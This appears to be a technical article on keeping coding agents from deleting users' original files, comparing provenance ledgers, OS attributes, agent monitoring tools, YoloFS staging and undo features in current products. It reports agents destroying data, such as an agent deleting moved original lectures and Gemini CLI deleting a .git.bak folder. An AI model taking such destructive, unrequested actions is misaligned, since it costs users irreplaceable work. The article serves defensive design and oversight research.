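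A ledger that relies on paths goes out of date when the lecturer renames `lecture07.docx` to `week7.docx` in the Finder, because it then lists a missing file and has no entry for the new name. This only makes the rule more cautious. Saving her own notes at a path that the ledger lists as generated is more dangerous, but step 1 would catch this because the hash would have changed.

Looking files up by hash avoids the problem with renames, but any edit gives a file a new hash. Identical files share an entry, so the ledger can't show which was the original. This matters less for deletion, because identical files are interchangeable as long as one remains. Empty files need an exception because they all have the same hash. The 110 empty placeholders in the Cowork case would have counted as copies of one another, and the rule would have let the agent delete the originals.

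A ledger can reduce these failures by storing each file's path, hash and file ID. If the lecturer renames a file, its hash still matches the ledger, and if she edits it in place, its path still matches. If she moves a file to another volume and then edits it, none of the three match and the file becomes `unknown`.

### Marks that macOS and Windows already write

macOS and Windows both mark downloaded files. On a Mac, browsers and other programs add an attribute named `com.apple.quarantine`. Another attribute can store the address a file came from, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *from quarantine to provenance extended attributes* (2024). Windows stores similar information in an alternate data stream named `Zone.Identifier`.

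A download mark shows that a file came from elsewhere, but not that the user could get it again. A colleague's only draft, sent as an email attachment, can have the same mark as a public PDF. The marks are also too common to identify disposable files. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025) found the quarantine mark on 48% of the 57,884 documents in one folder.

Recent versions of macOS use another attribute, `com.apple.provenance`, which 14% of the files in that folder had. It contains a number identifying an app that wrote to the file. macOS normally protects the attribute, and if a user deletes it, macOS restores it immediately, which is an advantage over a tag that an agent could erase.

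But using this attribute to decide what an agent may delete would put the user's work at risk. The Eclectic Light Company's *Quarantine, MACL and provenance* (2025) explains that Apple's own apps and App Store apps have no such number and leave any existing one unchanged. If a third-party agent writes a draft and the lecturer spends a week revising it in Pages, Apple's word processor, the attribute still identifies the agent's app.

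Renaming can also add the attribute, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Use Providable to check file histories* (2025). An original that a third-party app only moved could therefore look as though the app had written it. Apple designed the attribute for investigating malware, where it helps to know every file a suspicious program has touched, but deciding what to delete requires knowing whose content is in the file.

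### What the operating system can record

*Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) describes a version of Linux that recorded provenance automatically. When someone ran `sort a > b`, the system recorded that the sorting process had read `a`. When the process wrote its output to `b`, the system attached the process's record to that file. The record for `b` included the command, its inputs, the environment settings and the operating system version. The system could use such records to generate a script for making a file again, which is close to what step 3 of the deletion rule requires.

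The paper describes how one of the researchers had replaced the `rm` command with one that moved files to an intermediate folder, `~/etc/garbage`. Some recently deleted files then turned up in his public web folder. On an ordinary system, he needed nearly half an hour to discover that the garbage folder was a symbolic link to the web folder. The researchers write that their system would have shown that the files had been moved there from other locations. An agent that finds 40 lectures in `work` needs the same information.

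The system couldn't record anything that happened outside it. When the lecturer types a lecture, the operating system records only that a word processor wrote a file, and the record would look the same if the software had generated the text. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues let users add notes about a file's origin and kept these notes separate from what the system had observed. Coding agents can avoid most of this problem by treating every file that existed before the session as the user's, but this doesn't cover a file that the lecturer creates while the agent is working.

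Recording everything also slowed the researchers' 500 MHz computer, which took 3.0 seconds instead of 0.9 to create 2,500 small files. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that has a narrower purpose and causes less slowdown. It tracks agents with eBPF, a way to run small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. In the paper's tests, the tool slowed a demanding series of file and process operations by 0.2% to 3.5%.

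Agent-Warden marks the agent's processes and every file they write to. A rename neither adds nor removes a mark. The difference shows up in the lecturer's two runs:

| Command | What happens on the disk | Are the files in `work` marked? |
|---|---|---|
| `cp lectures/*.docx work/` | The agent's process writes 40 new files | Yes |
| `mv lectures/*.docx work/` | 40 existing files get new paths | No |

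A harness that let the agent delete only marked files would therefore block `rm -r work` after the move and allow it after the copy. Cui and colleagues didn't test this, and their tool records operations without blocking them. But the sequence they tested included a rename, which the tool recorded correctly in all 30 runs of each of its two versions on both test computers.

The marks still don't reliably show which files are safe to delete. If the agent corrects one page reference in an original, the whole file gets a mark. Moving originals to another volume also marks them, because `mv` copies files between volumes. A program that reads a marked file also passes the mark to files it saves later. If the lecturer's word processor opens a document that the agent wrote and then saves her own notes, the notes will probably get a mark too.

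Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues similarly found that simple sorted files had `/bin/mount` in their ancestry, because a standard Linux library reads a file that `mount` updates. Under PROV, therefore, the fact that a process used one entity and generated another doesn't prove that the second derives from the first. PROV's example is a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas.

Losing a mark is less serious than having a false one. Agent-Warden keeps its marks in memory, so a restart erases them. A harness following the rule above would then delete nothing without the user's agreement. Cui and colleagues suggest that a later version store the marks in extended attributes. The journal in Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS also records the old and new paths of each rename, though its purpose is to let the user review or undo an agent's changes.

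### What Git knows about moves

Git doesn't store renames, though programmers may expect it to have this history already. A commit records which paths existed and what they contained. When a user asks for the changes between two commits, Git looks for a file that disappeared and a similar one that appeared, and reports the pair as a rename. By default, the two files must be at least 50% similar.

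This works well for program code that someone has moved and lightly edited. It is less reliable for the lecturer's Word documents, which are compressed, so a small correction can change a large part of the file. Git may then report the move as a deletion and an unrelated new file. It can also pair the wrong files if several are alike.

The timing of commits matters too. Suppose the lecturer commits her 40 lectures, and the agent then moves them to `work`, makes the PDFs and deletes `work` before the next commit. That commit will show 40 deleted Word documents and 40 new PDFs, with no trace of `work`. She can restore the lectures from the earlier commit, but the agent couldn't have learned from the commit history that `work` held the originals.

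If she never committed a lecture, Git has neither its content nor its history. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git also misses files outside the repository and files the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. And since Git stores its history in an ordinary folder, an agent can delete it, as Gemini CLI did with `.git.bak`.

### Provenance records in current agents

No widely used coding agent appears to tag files by origin and check the tags before deleting anything. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) write in *K-Dense BYOK* that general-purpose coding agents keep no research record beyond a chat transcript and a list of commands, but they are describing competitors and didn't test any of those agents.

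Their own product, K-Dense BYOK, does keep a record for each file. It is a free research assistant for scientists, built on the same Pi harness that Woolford and Suzuki studied. For every tool call, it logs the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files that the step read or wrote, along with their hashes. Opening a file in the application shows which step produced it and what that step read.

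Shell commands are harder to record than the agent's built-in tools because they don't have to name the files they change. The application therefore compares the working folder before and after each command. It labels the link between a step and a file `observed` if it can identify which step made the change, and `inferred` if a neighbouring step might have made it. If the only evidence is the model's own statement, the application labels the link `declared` and never upgrades it.

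The log has limits that would matter in a large reorganisation. It keeps at most 200 file links for each step and reports how many it dropped, so it could cover the lecturer's 40 files but not all 883 photos in the Cursor user's bulk rename. It doesn't hash files over 512 MB, and it misses any change that leaves both a file's size and modification time the same.

Brueckner and colleagues designed the log so that people could check the agent's scientific claims, not to control deletions. They compared the product with two other research platforms but didn't score the log, so there is no evidence yet that the log prevents lost files. It does contain much of the information the deletion rule needs.

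*TrajLong* (2026) instead trains models to work out provenance themselves. It turns recorded coding-agent sessions into questions about what a file contains at a given point and where the content came from. A program reconstructs the answers from the recorded operations that clearly succeeded. The program separately flags shell commands and sub-agents that may have changed files without leaving a record.

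Such training could help an agent that still has the `mv` in its context but doesn't connect it with the clean-up. It can't restore a command that compaction has removed. The need for flags also shows that a file's origin can't always be determined, even from a complete transcript.

### When the labels mislead

A file can be irreplaceable even if the agent created it. If the lecturer asks an agent to draft an exam and approves the result, the same request tomorrow will probably produce a different exam. Text from a language model should therefore fail the reproducibility test in step 3, even if the ledger lists every input. A record of how software made each of the 50 deleted vocal samples would have left out the user's selection.

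A derived file can also become irreplaceable later, as Rajiv's table of bookmarks would have if Git hadn't kept the 474 deleted notes. The rule handles this case because it requires checking that the inputs still exist before the file is deleted, whereas a permanent label such as `disposable` would stay on the file even after its inputs were gone.

A software build can produce thousands of files with incomplete records. If the harness treats them all as originals and stops to ask at each clean-up, the user will soon approve every request. To reduce the number of questions, the harness could give each task its own scratch folder and record every file that a command writes there. It could then ask one question about the few files it cannot account for, instead of listing the whole folder.

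An agent may still damage the record by accident. Mac users sometimes run `xattr -cr` to clear the quarantine mark from a folder, and the command also removes other unprotected attributes. An agent could do the same while fixing an unrelated problem. The rule would protect files that lost their labels this way, but a script that wrongly labelled everything in `work` as generated could expose the lectures to deletion.

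The harness should write the ledger itself and keep it where the agent's commands can't change it. K-Dense BYOK only partly protects its log. The agent has no tool for writing to the log, but the log is in the project folder and the agent's shell commands run under the user's account, so a command could alter it or delete it along with the project. A sandbox rule that makes the ledger's folder read-only would prevent this.

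A protected ledger helps only if the harness checks it before every deletion. Building that check into the filesystem would cover even deletions made by a Python script.

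## Holding changes back until they are reviewed

A filesystem can also protect the lectures by staging the agent's changes, which means keeping them apart from the real files until someone accepts them. A mistaken move or deletion does no harm in the meantime, even if there is no record of whose the lectures are and nobody knows which files are originals.

YoloFS, the experimental filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, stages everything an agent does. It runs on top of the computer's ordinary filesystem, which they call the base. The agent's commands can reach files, including those outside the project, only through YoloFS. The agent sees its changes as though they had already happened, while the base stays as it was.

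### How YoloFS stages a move

YoloFS keeps a session's changes in three places:

- The file store is a folder that holds the contents of every file the agent has created or changed, each under a number.
- The override tree lists the paths the agent has affected and what each one now leads to, which can be a numbered file in the store, a file somewhere in the base, or nothing. Any path that isn't in the tree leads to the base as usual.
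- The journal lists the changes to the tree in order. An `S` record stages a new or changed file, a `D` record deletes a path, and an `R` record renames one. Each record also notes what the path led to before.

Suppose the lecturer's agent runs its four commands in YoloFS, moving the Word documents to `work`, making the PDFs and deleting `work`. Zhong and colleagues didn't test this task, but the design determines what should happen to lecture 7:

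| Command | Journal record | `lectures/lecture07.docx` leads to | `work/lecture07.docx` leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mkdir work` | `S` for the folder | The base file | Nothing |
| `mv` | `R` from `lectures` to `work` | Nothing | The base file `lectures/lecture07.docx` |
| `soffice` | `S` for the PDF | Nothing | The base file `lectures/lecture07.docx` |
| `rm -r work` | `D` for the document, then for the folder | Nothing | Nothing |

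The document stays in the same place on the disk. The second command only changes the path that leads to it, and the fourth removes its last remaining path.

When the lecturer runs `yolo review`, YoloFS replays the journal and compares the result with the base. It should list 40 deleted files, `lectures/lecture01.docx` to `lectures/lecture40.docx`, and 40 new PDFs. The `work` folder doesn't appear, because it didn't exist before the session or at the end of it. The lecturer can learn much more from this list than from a prompt to approve `rm -r work`, because it shows the deletions under the names she gave her files.

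The agent gets a less useful list because YoloFS's snapshot after each command covers only that command's changes. After the clean-up, the agent would see the 40 deletions it expected in `work`. YoloFS could also display each document's place in the base, since the `D` records contain it.

If the lecturer runs `yolo abort`, YoloFS discards the override tree, the stored files and the journal. All 40 Word documents are still in `lectures`, but the PDFs are gone. To keep both, the agent can return to the snapshot taken before the clean-up, move the documents back and remove the empty folder. The review should then list only the new PDFs. Only the user can commit the changes to the base or abort them.

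The same design would have helped the Cursor user whose 883 photos all got the same name. The review would have listed 882 deletions and one rename, and the user could have aborted, leaving every photo in place. If an agent swaps the names of two files, YoloFS uses temporary names when it commits the change, so neither file overwrites the other.

### Why overlays are slow to rename files

Staging predates coding agents. An overlay filesystem puts a writable layer on top of a read-only one and presents the two as one filesystem. When a program changes a file from the read-only layer, the overlay copies the file to the writable layer and changes the copy. When a program deletes a file from the read-only layer, the overlay adds a marker to the writable layer that hides the file.

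Linux's version, OverlayFS, handles a rename the same way. It copies the whole file to the upper layer, gives the copy its new name, and hides the original. Moving a folder of recordings one file at a time therefore takes as much time and disk space as copying it. OverlayFS has an option that avoids copying when a program renames a folder, but it is off by default and doesn't help with single files.

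YoloFS avoids the copying because a path in its override tree can lead to a file elsewhere in the base.

Snapshots also slow an overlay down. Each one freezes the upper layer and adds another, so the system may have to search every layer to find a file. In the researchers' tests, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots. YoloFS marks each snapshot in its journal and uses only the current tree to find files, so extra snapshots didn't slow ordinary reads or file creation.

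Zhong and colleagues measured the overhead on a Linux server with a solid-state drive. YoloFS read and wrote a 1 GB staged file at within 2% of the speed of ext4, the ordinary filesystem underneath, while OverlayFS was up to 23% slower than ext4. They also reproduced a developer's work on the Linux kernel, including repeated edits and builds. YoloFS took about as long as ext4, apart from an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files to the base. At that rate, the lecturer wouldn't notice the delay when committing her 80 changes. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS on the same work.

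YoloFS's designers took these measurements themselves, and they had to adapt OverlayFS to imitate some of YoloFS's features. YoloFS still copies a file when a program opens it for writing, even to change a single word. It keeps the earlier version at each snapshot, so five commands that each edit a 10 GB video could use 50 GB of space.

### Other snapshot systems

Zhong and colleagues compare YoloFS with several other recent systems for agents:

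| System | How it keeps earlier states | Likely drawback for large files |
|---|---|---|
| AgentFS | Stores files in a database and copies the database to make a snapshot | Each snapshot may take as long as copying all the files |
| BranchFS | Stacks workspaces on top of one another | Slow reads and writes |
| DeltaBox | Adds OverlayFS layers as the agent works | Renaming a file probably still copies it |

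The first and third drawbacks are inferences from the designs. The second comes from the researchers' tests, in which BranchFS was up to 93% slower than ext4 at reading and writing. It also added more than two minutes to a kernel build that normally took 20 seconds, and a bug then stopped the build. According to Zhong and colleagues, AgentFS and DeltaBox can restore earlier states but don't show what each command changed. An agent or a user would have to notice the loss some other way before asking for a restore.

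Filesystems with built-in snapshots, such as ZFS, can also bring back lost files, as one did for the `.git.bak` folder that Gemini CLI deleted. But rolling back a whole filesystem also discards whatever the user has done since the snapshot, so the lecturer would lose any work on a new lecture.

### What undo covers in current products

YoloFS is free, but it runs only on Linux. Most users have to rely on the undo feature in their agent's harness, and only some of these features cover shell commands.

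According to Anthropic, Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every prompt but tracks only changes that Claude makes with its file editing tools, not those made by shell commands. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes the same limit for developers who build their own agents with the company's software. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, also leaves out changes made by shell commands.

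All four of the lecturer's commands ran in the shell, so Claude Code's rewind menu would offer to restore or summarise the conversation, but not to restore any files. Restoring the conversation can itself be risky. If she does this between the `mv` and the clean-up, and returns to a point before the move, the documents stay in `work` but the model's context no longer includes the `mv`, as can also happen after compaction.

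Codex's command-line version no longer has a working undo command. *Commit Graph* (2026), a copy of the project's change log, lists a 27 April change that removed "ghost snapshots" and made the undo command display a message that the feature is unavailable. In *Granular change review using Git in Codex*, a user describes an "Undo" button that typically reverts a whole task, so another form of undo may exist elsewhere in the product.

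The Codex app's review pane shows the state of the user's Git repository, including changes from any source, according to OpenAI's *Review*. The user can revert all the changes, one file, or part of a file. If the lecturer had committed her documents to Git, the pane should show 40 deletions after the clean-up. If she had never added them to Git, it would show only the PDFs.

Gemini CLI's checkpoints are off by default. When the user turns them on, Gemini CLI saves the whole project in a separate Git repository before it runs a tool that changes files. Google's *Checkpointing* gives two editing tools as examples and doesn't mention shell commands. If the lecturer's agent had edited a file before running `mv`, a checkpoint would have saved the lectures in their old place, but the agent made no such edit. Tabnine's agent has a similar feature, and Tabnine specifies that shell commands don't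 trigger it.

The coverage of Cursor's checkpoints is harder to establish. In July 2025, Cursor described them as snapshots of "Agent's changes", which may or may not include changes made by shell commands. In a 2026 reply to *Cursor caused file deletion during migration*, the company's staff wrote that checkpoints revert the "entire workspace". According to a reply in *Cursor 3*, Cursor creates a checkpoint on every prompt when the agent makes code changes.

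Users have reported that checkpoints do not always undo an agent's changes. In *Agent wipes files; not recoverable through Agent Checkpoints*, a user of a September 2025 version could undo a change only through Git. *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* describes a March 2026 test version that undid the main agent's changes but not its sub-agents' changes.

Some other products do track changes made by shell commands. GitHub's Copilot CLI takes a snapshot of the workspace at each prompt, and GitHub confirms that rewinding reverses the effects of shell commands. OpenCode's *Undo* describes an open-source agent that compares the project folder before and after each step, so it detects changes made by any tool. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes another agent that saves the project's files whenever it changes a file or runs a command.

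For the lecturer, asking for an undo just after `rm -r work` would have these results:

| Product | Would she get the Word documents back? |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | No |
| Codex command line | No, but Git could restore any she had committed |
| Gemini CLI | Only if a checkpoint from before the move existed |
| Cursor | Unclear |
| Copilot CLI | Yes, if its Git snapshot included them |
| OpenCode | Yes, if its Git snapshot included them |
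| Cline | Probably, because it takes a snapshot at every command |

The Git requirement excludes many people who work with ordinary documents. OpenCode also leaves out files that Git ignores, and files over 2 MiB that the user hasn't added to Git. Docker's own agent has similar limits. The researcher's 40 interview recordings would probably all exceed the size limit, so undo wouldn't restore them, though a user who has seen it work on small text files could expect it to.

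### When undo deletes files

A program undoes the creation of a file by deleting it, so it has to distinguish files the agent created from files the agent only moved or edited. An agent has to make the same distinction before it cleans up.

In *Lost dozens of files*, a Cursor user described how the agent moved all of an app's code into another folder with a shell command, which broke the app. When the user restored an earlier checkpoint, Cursor deleted the files from the new folder without putting them back in the old one. Cursor may have deleted the files because it took them for new ones, and failed to restore them because it had no saved copies from their old location, but the report doesn't establish this.

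Google's Antigravity had a similar problem with files that the agent had edited. According to a forum post, *Bug Report*, a user who clicked "Restore" on an earlier message got a list of files to delete, including files that the agent had only modified since that message. If the user confirmed, Antigravity deleted them instead of restoring their earlier contents. A second user had lost files this way twice in one day and recovered them from Git. A later reply stated that the problem "should now be resolved", without giving a cause. A Cursor user reported much the same behaviour in *Deletes files when reverting* (2025).

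Rewinding to a snapshot in Copilot CLI deletes files by design. GitHub warns that rewinding permanently deletes every file created in the workspace since the snapshot, whether or not Git tracks it. If the lecturer writes a new lecture in the same folder while the agent is working, rewinding deletes it along with the agent's files.

An undo feature can avoid most of these losses by saving the current state before it restores an older one. OpenCode does this for the files it tracks, so the user can reverse an undo until they send another prompt. YoloFS keeps abandoned states until the session ends, so the agent can return to them. It can also distinguish a renamed file from a new one, because its journal records renames.

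### What a reviewer can miss

Staging gives the lecturer a chance to reject a deletion, but she still has to recognise that it is a mistake. She asked for PDFs, and the review shows 40 Word documents deleted and 40 PDFs in their place. She could easily assume that converting a file is supposed to remove the original.

Claude Code still made the same kind of mistake in three of the 11 hidden-damage tests with YoloFS, including "deploy". Zhong and colleagues class these three as "user-correctable" because a user could still reject the changes. But a program played the user's part in these tests, so they don't show how often a person would reject such changes.

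The final review also matters more with YoloFS because the user gets fewer prompts along the way. In the researchers' 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user's input 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Having fewer prompts is sensible if the user reads the review carefully. But after a large reorganisation, the review may list hundreds of renames, and it is easy to overlook one deleted original among them.

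The review is also less informative if the move and the deletion happen in different sessions. Suppose the lecturer's agent stops after making the PDFs. The review lists 40 documents renamed from `lectures` to `work`. This looks harmless, so she commits the changes. The following week, another agent clears `work`. The new review compares the disk with its state at the start of that session, so it lists deletions in `work` but doesn't show that the files came from `lectures`.

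Once she commits that deletion, YoloFS deletes the documents from the base, and she needs a backup to get them back. Committing can also overwrite her work. If the agent corrects lecture 7 in YoloFS while she edits the real file, committing, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, replaces her version with the agent's. She can avoid this by not editing the real files until she has reviewed the session, or by comparing the two versions before committing.

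### Showing the last copy

A review screen could make the lecturer's decision much easier by listing lost content separately from ordinary changes. For her task, it might look like this:

```
LAST COPY OF THIS CONTENT
  40 Word documents, in lectures/ before this session
  No identical files will remain in your home folder

NEW
  40 PDFs in lectures/

[Restore documents, keep PDFs]  [Accept all]  [Undo all]
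```

YoloFS already has most of the information needed for this. At the end of a session, it can find every base file that no path leads to any more and every base file that the agent has overwritten. It could then search for identical files, comparing hashes only where the sizes match. The screen has to show which area was searched, because other copies may be on a disconnected drive. Links and empty placeholders need the same care here as in the deletion rule.

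Grouping would shorten the list of renames. One line reading "40 files moved from `lectures` to `work`, contents unchanged" is easier to check than 40 separate lines. For the photos, "883 files before, 1 after" would make the loss obvious. The user should still be able to open a group and restore a single file from it.

The screen also needs a record that lasts beyond one session. With the ledger of file origins, the later review could show that the documents in `work` came from `lectures`, even though the lecturer had committed the move a week earlier. The commit could also move files marked as last copies to a dated archive instead of erasing them, which would give her a few more weeks to notice that her lectures are missing.
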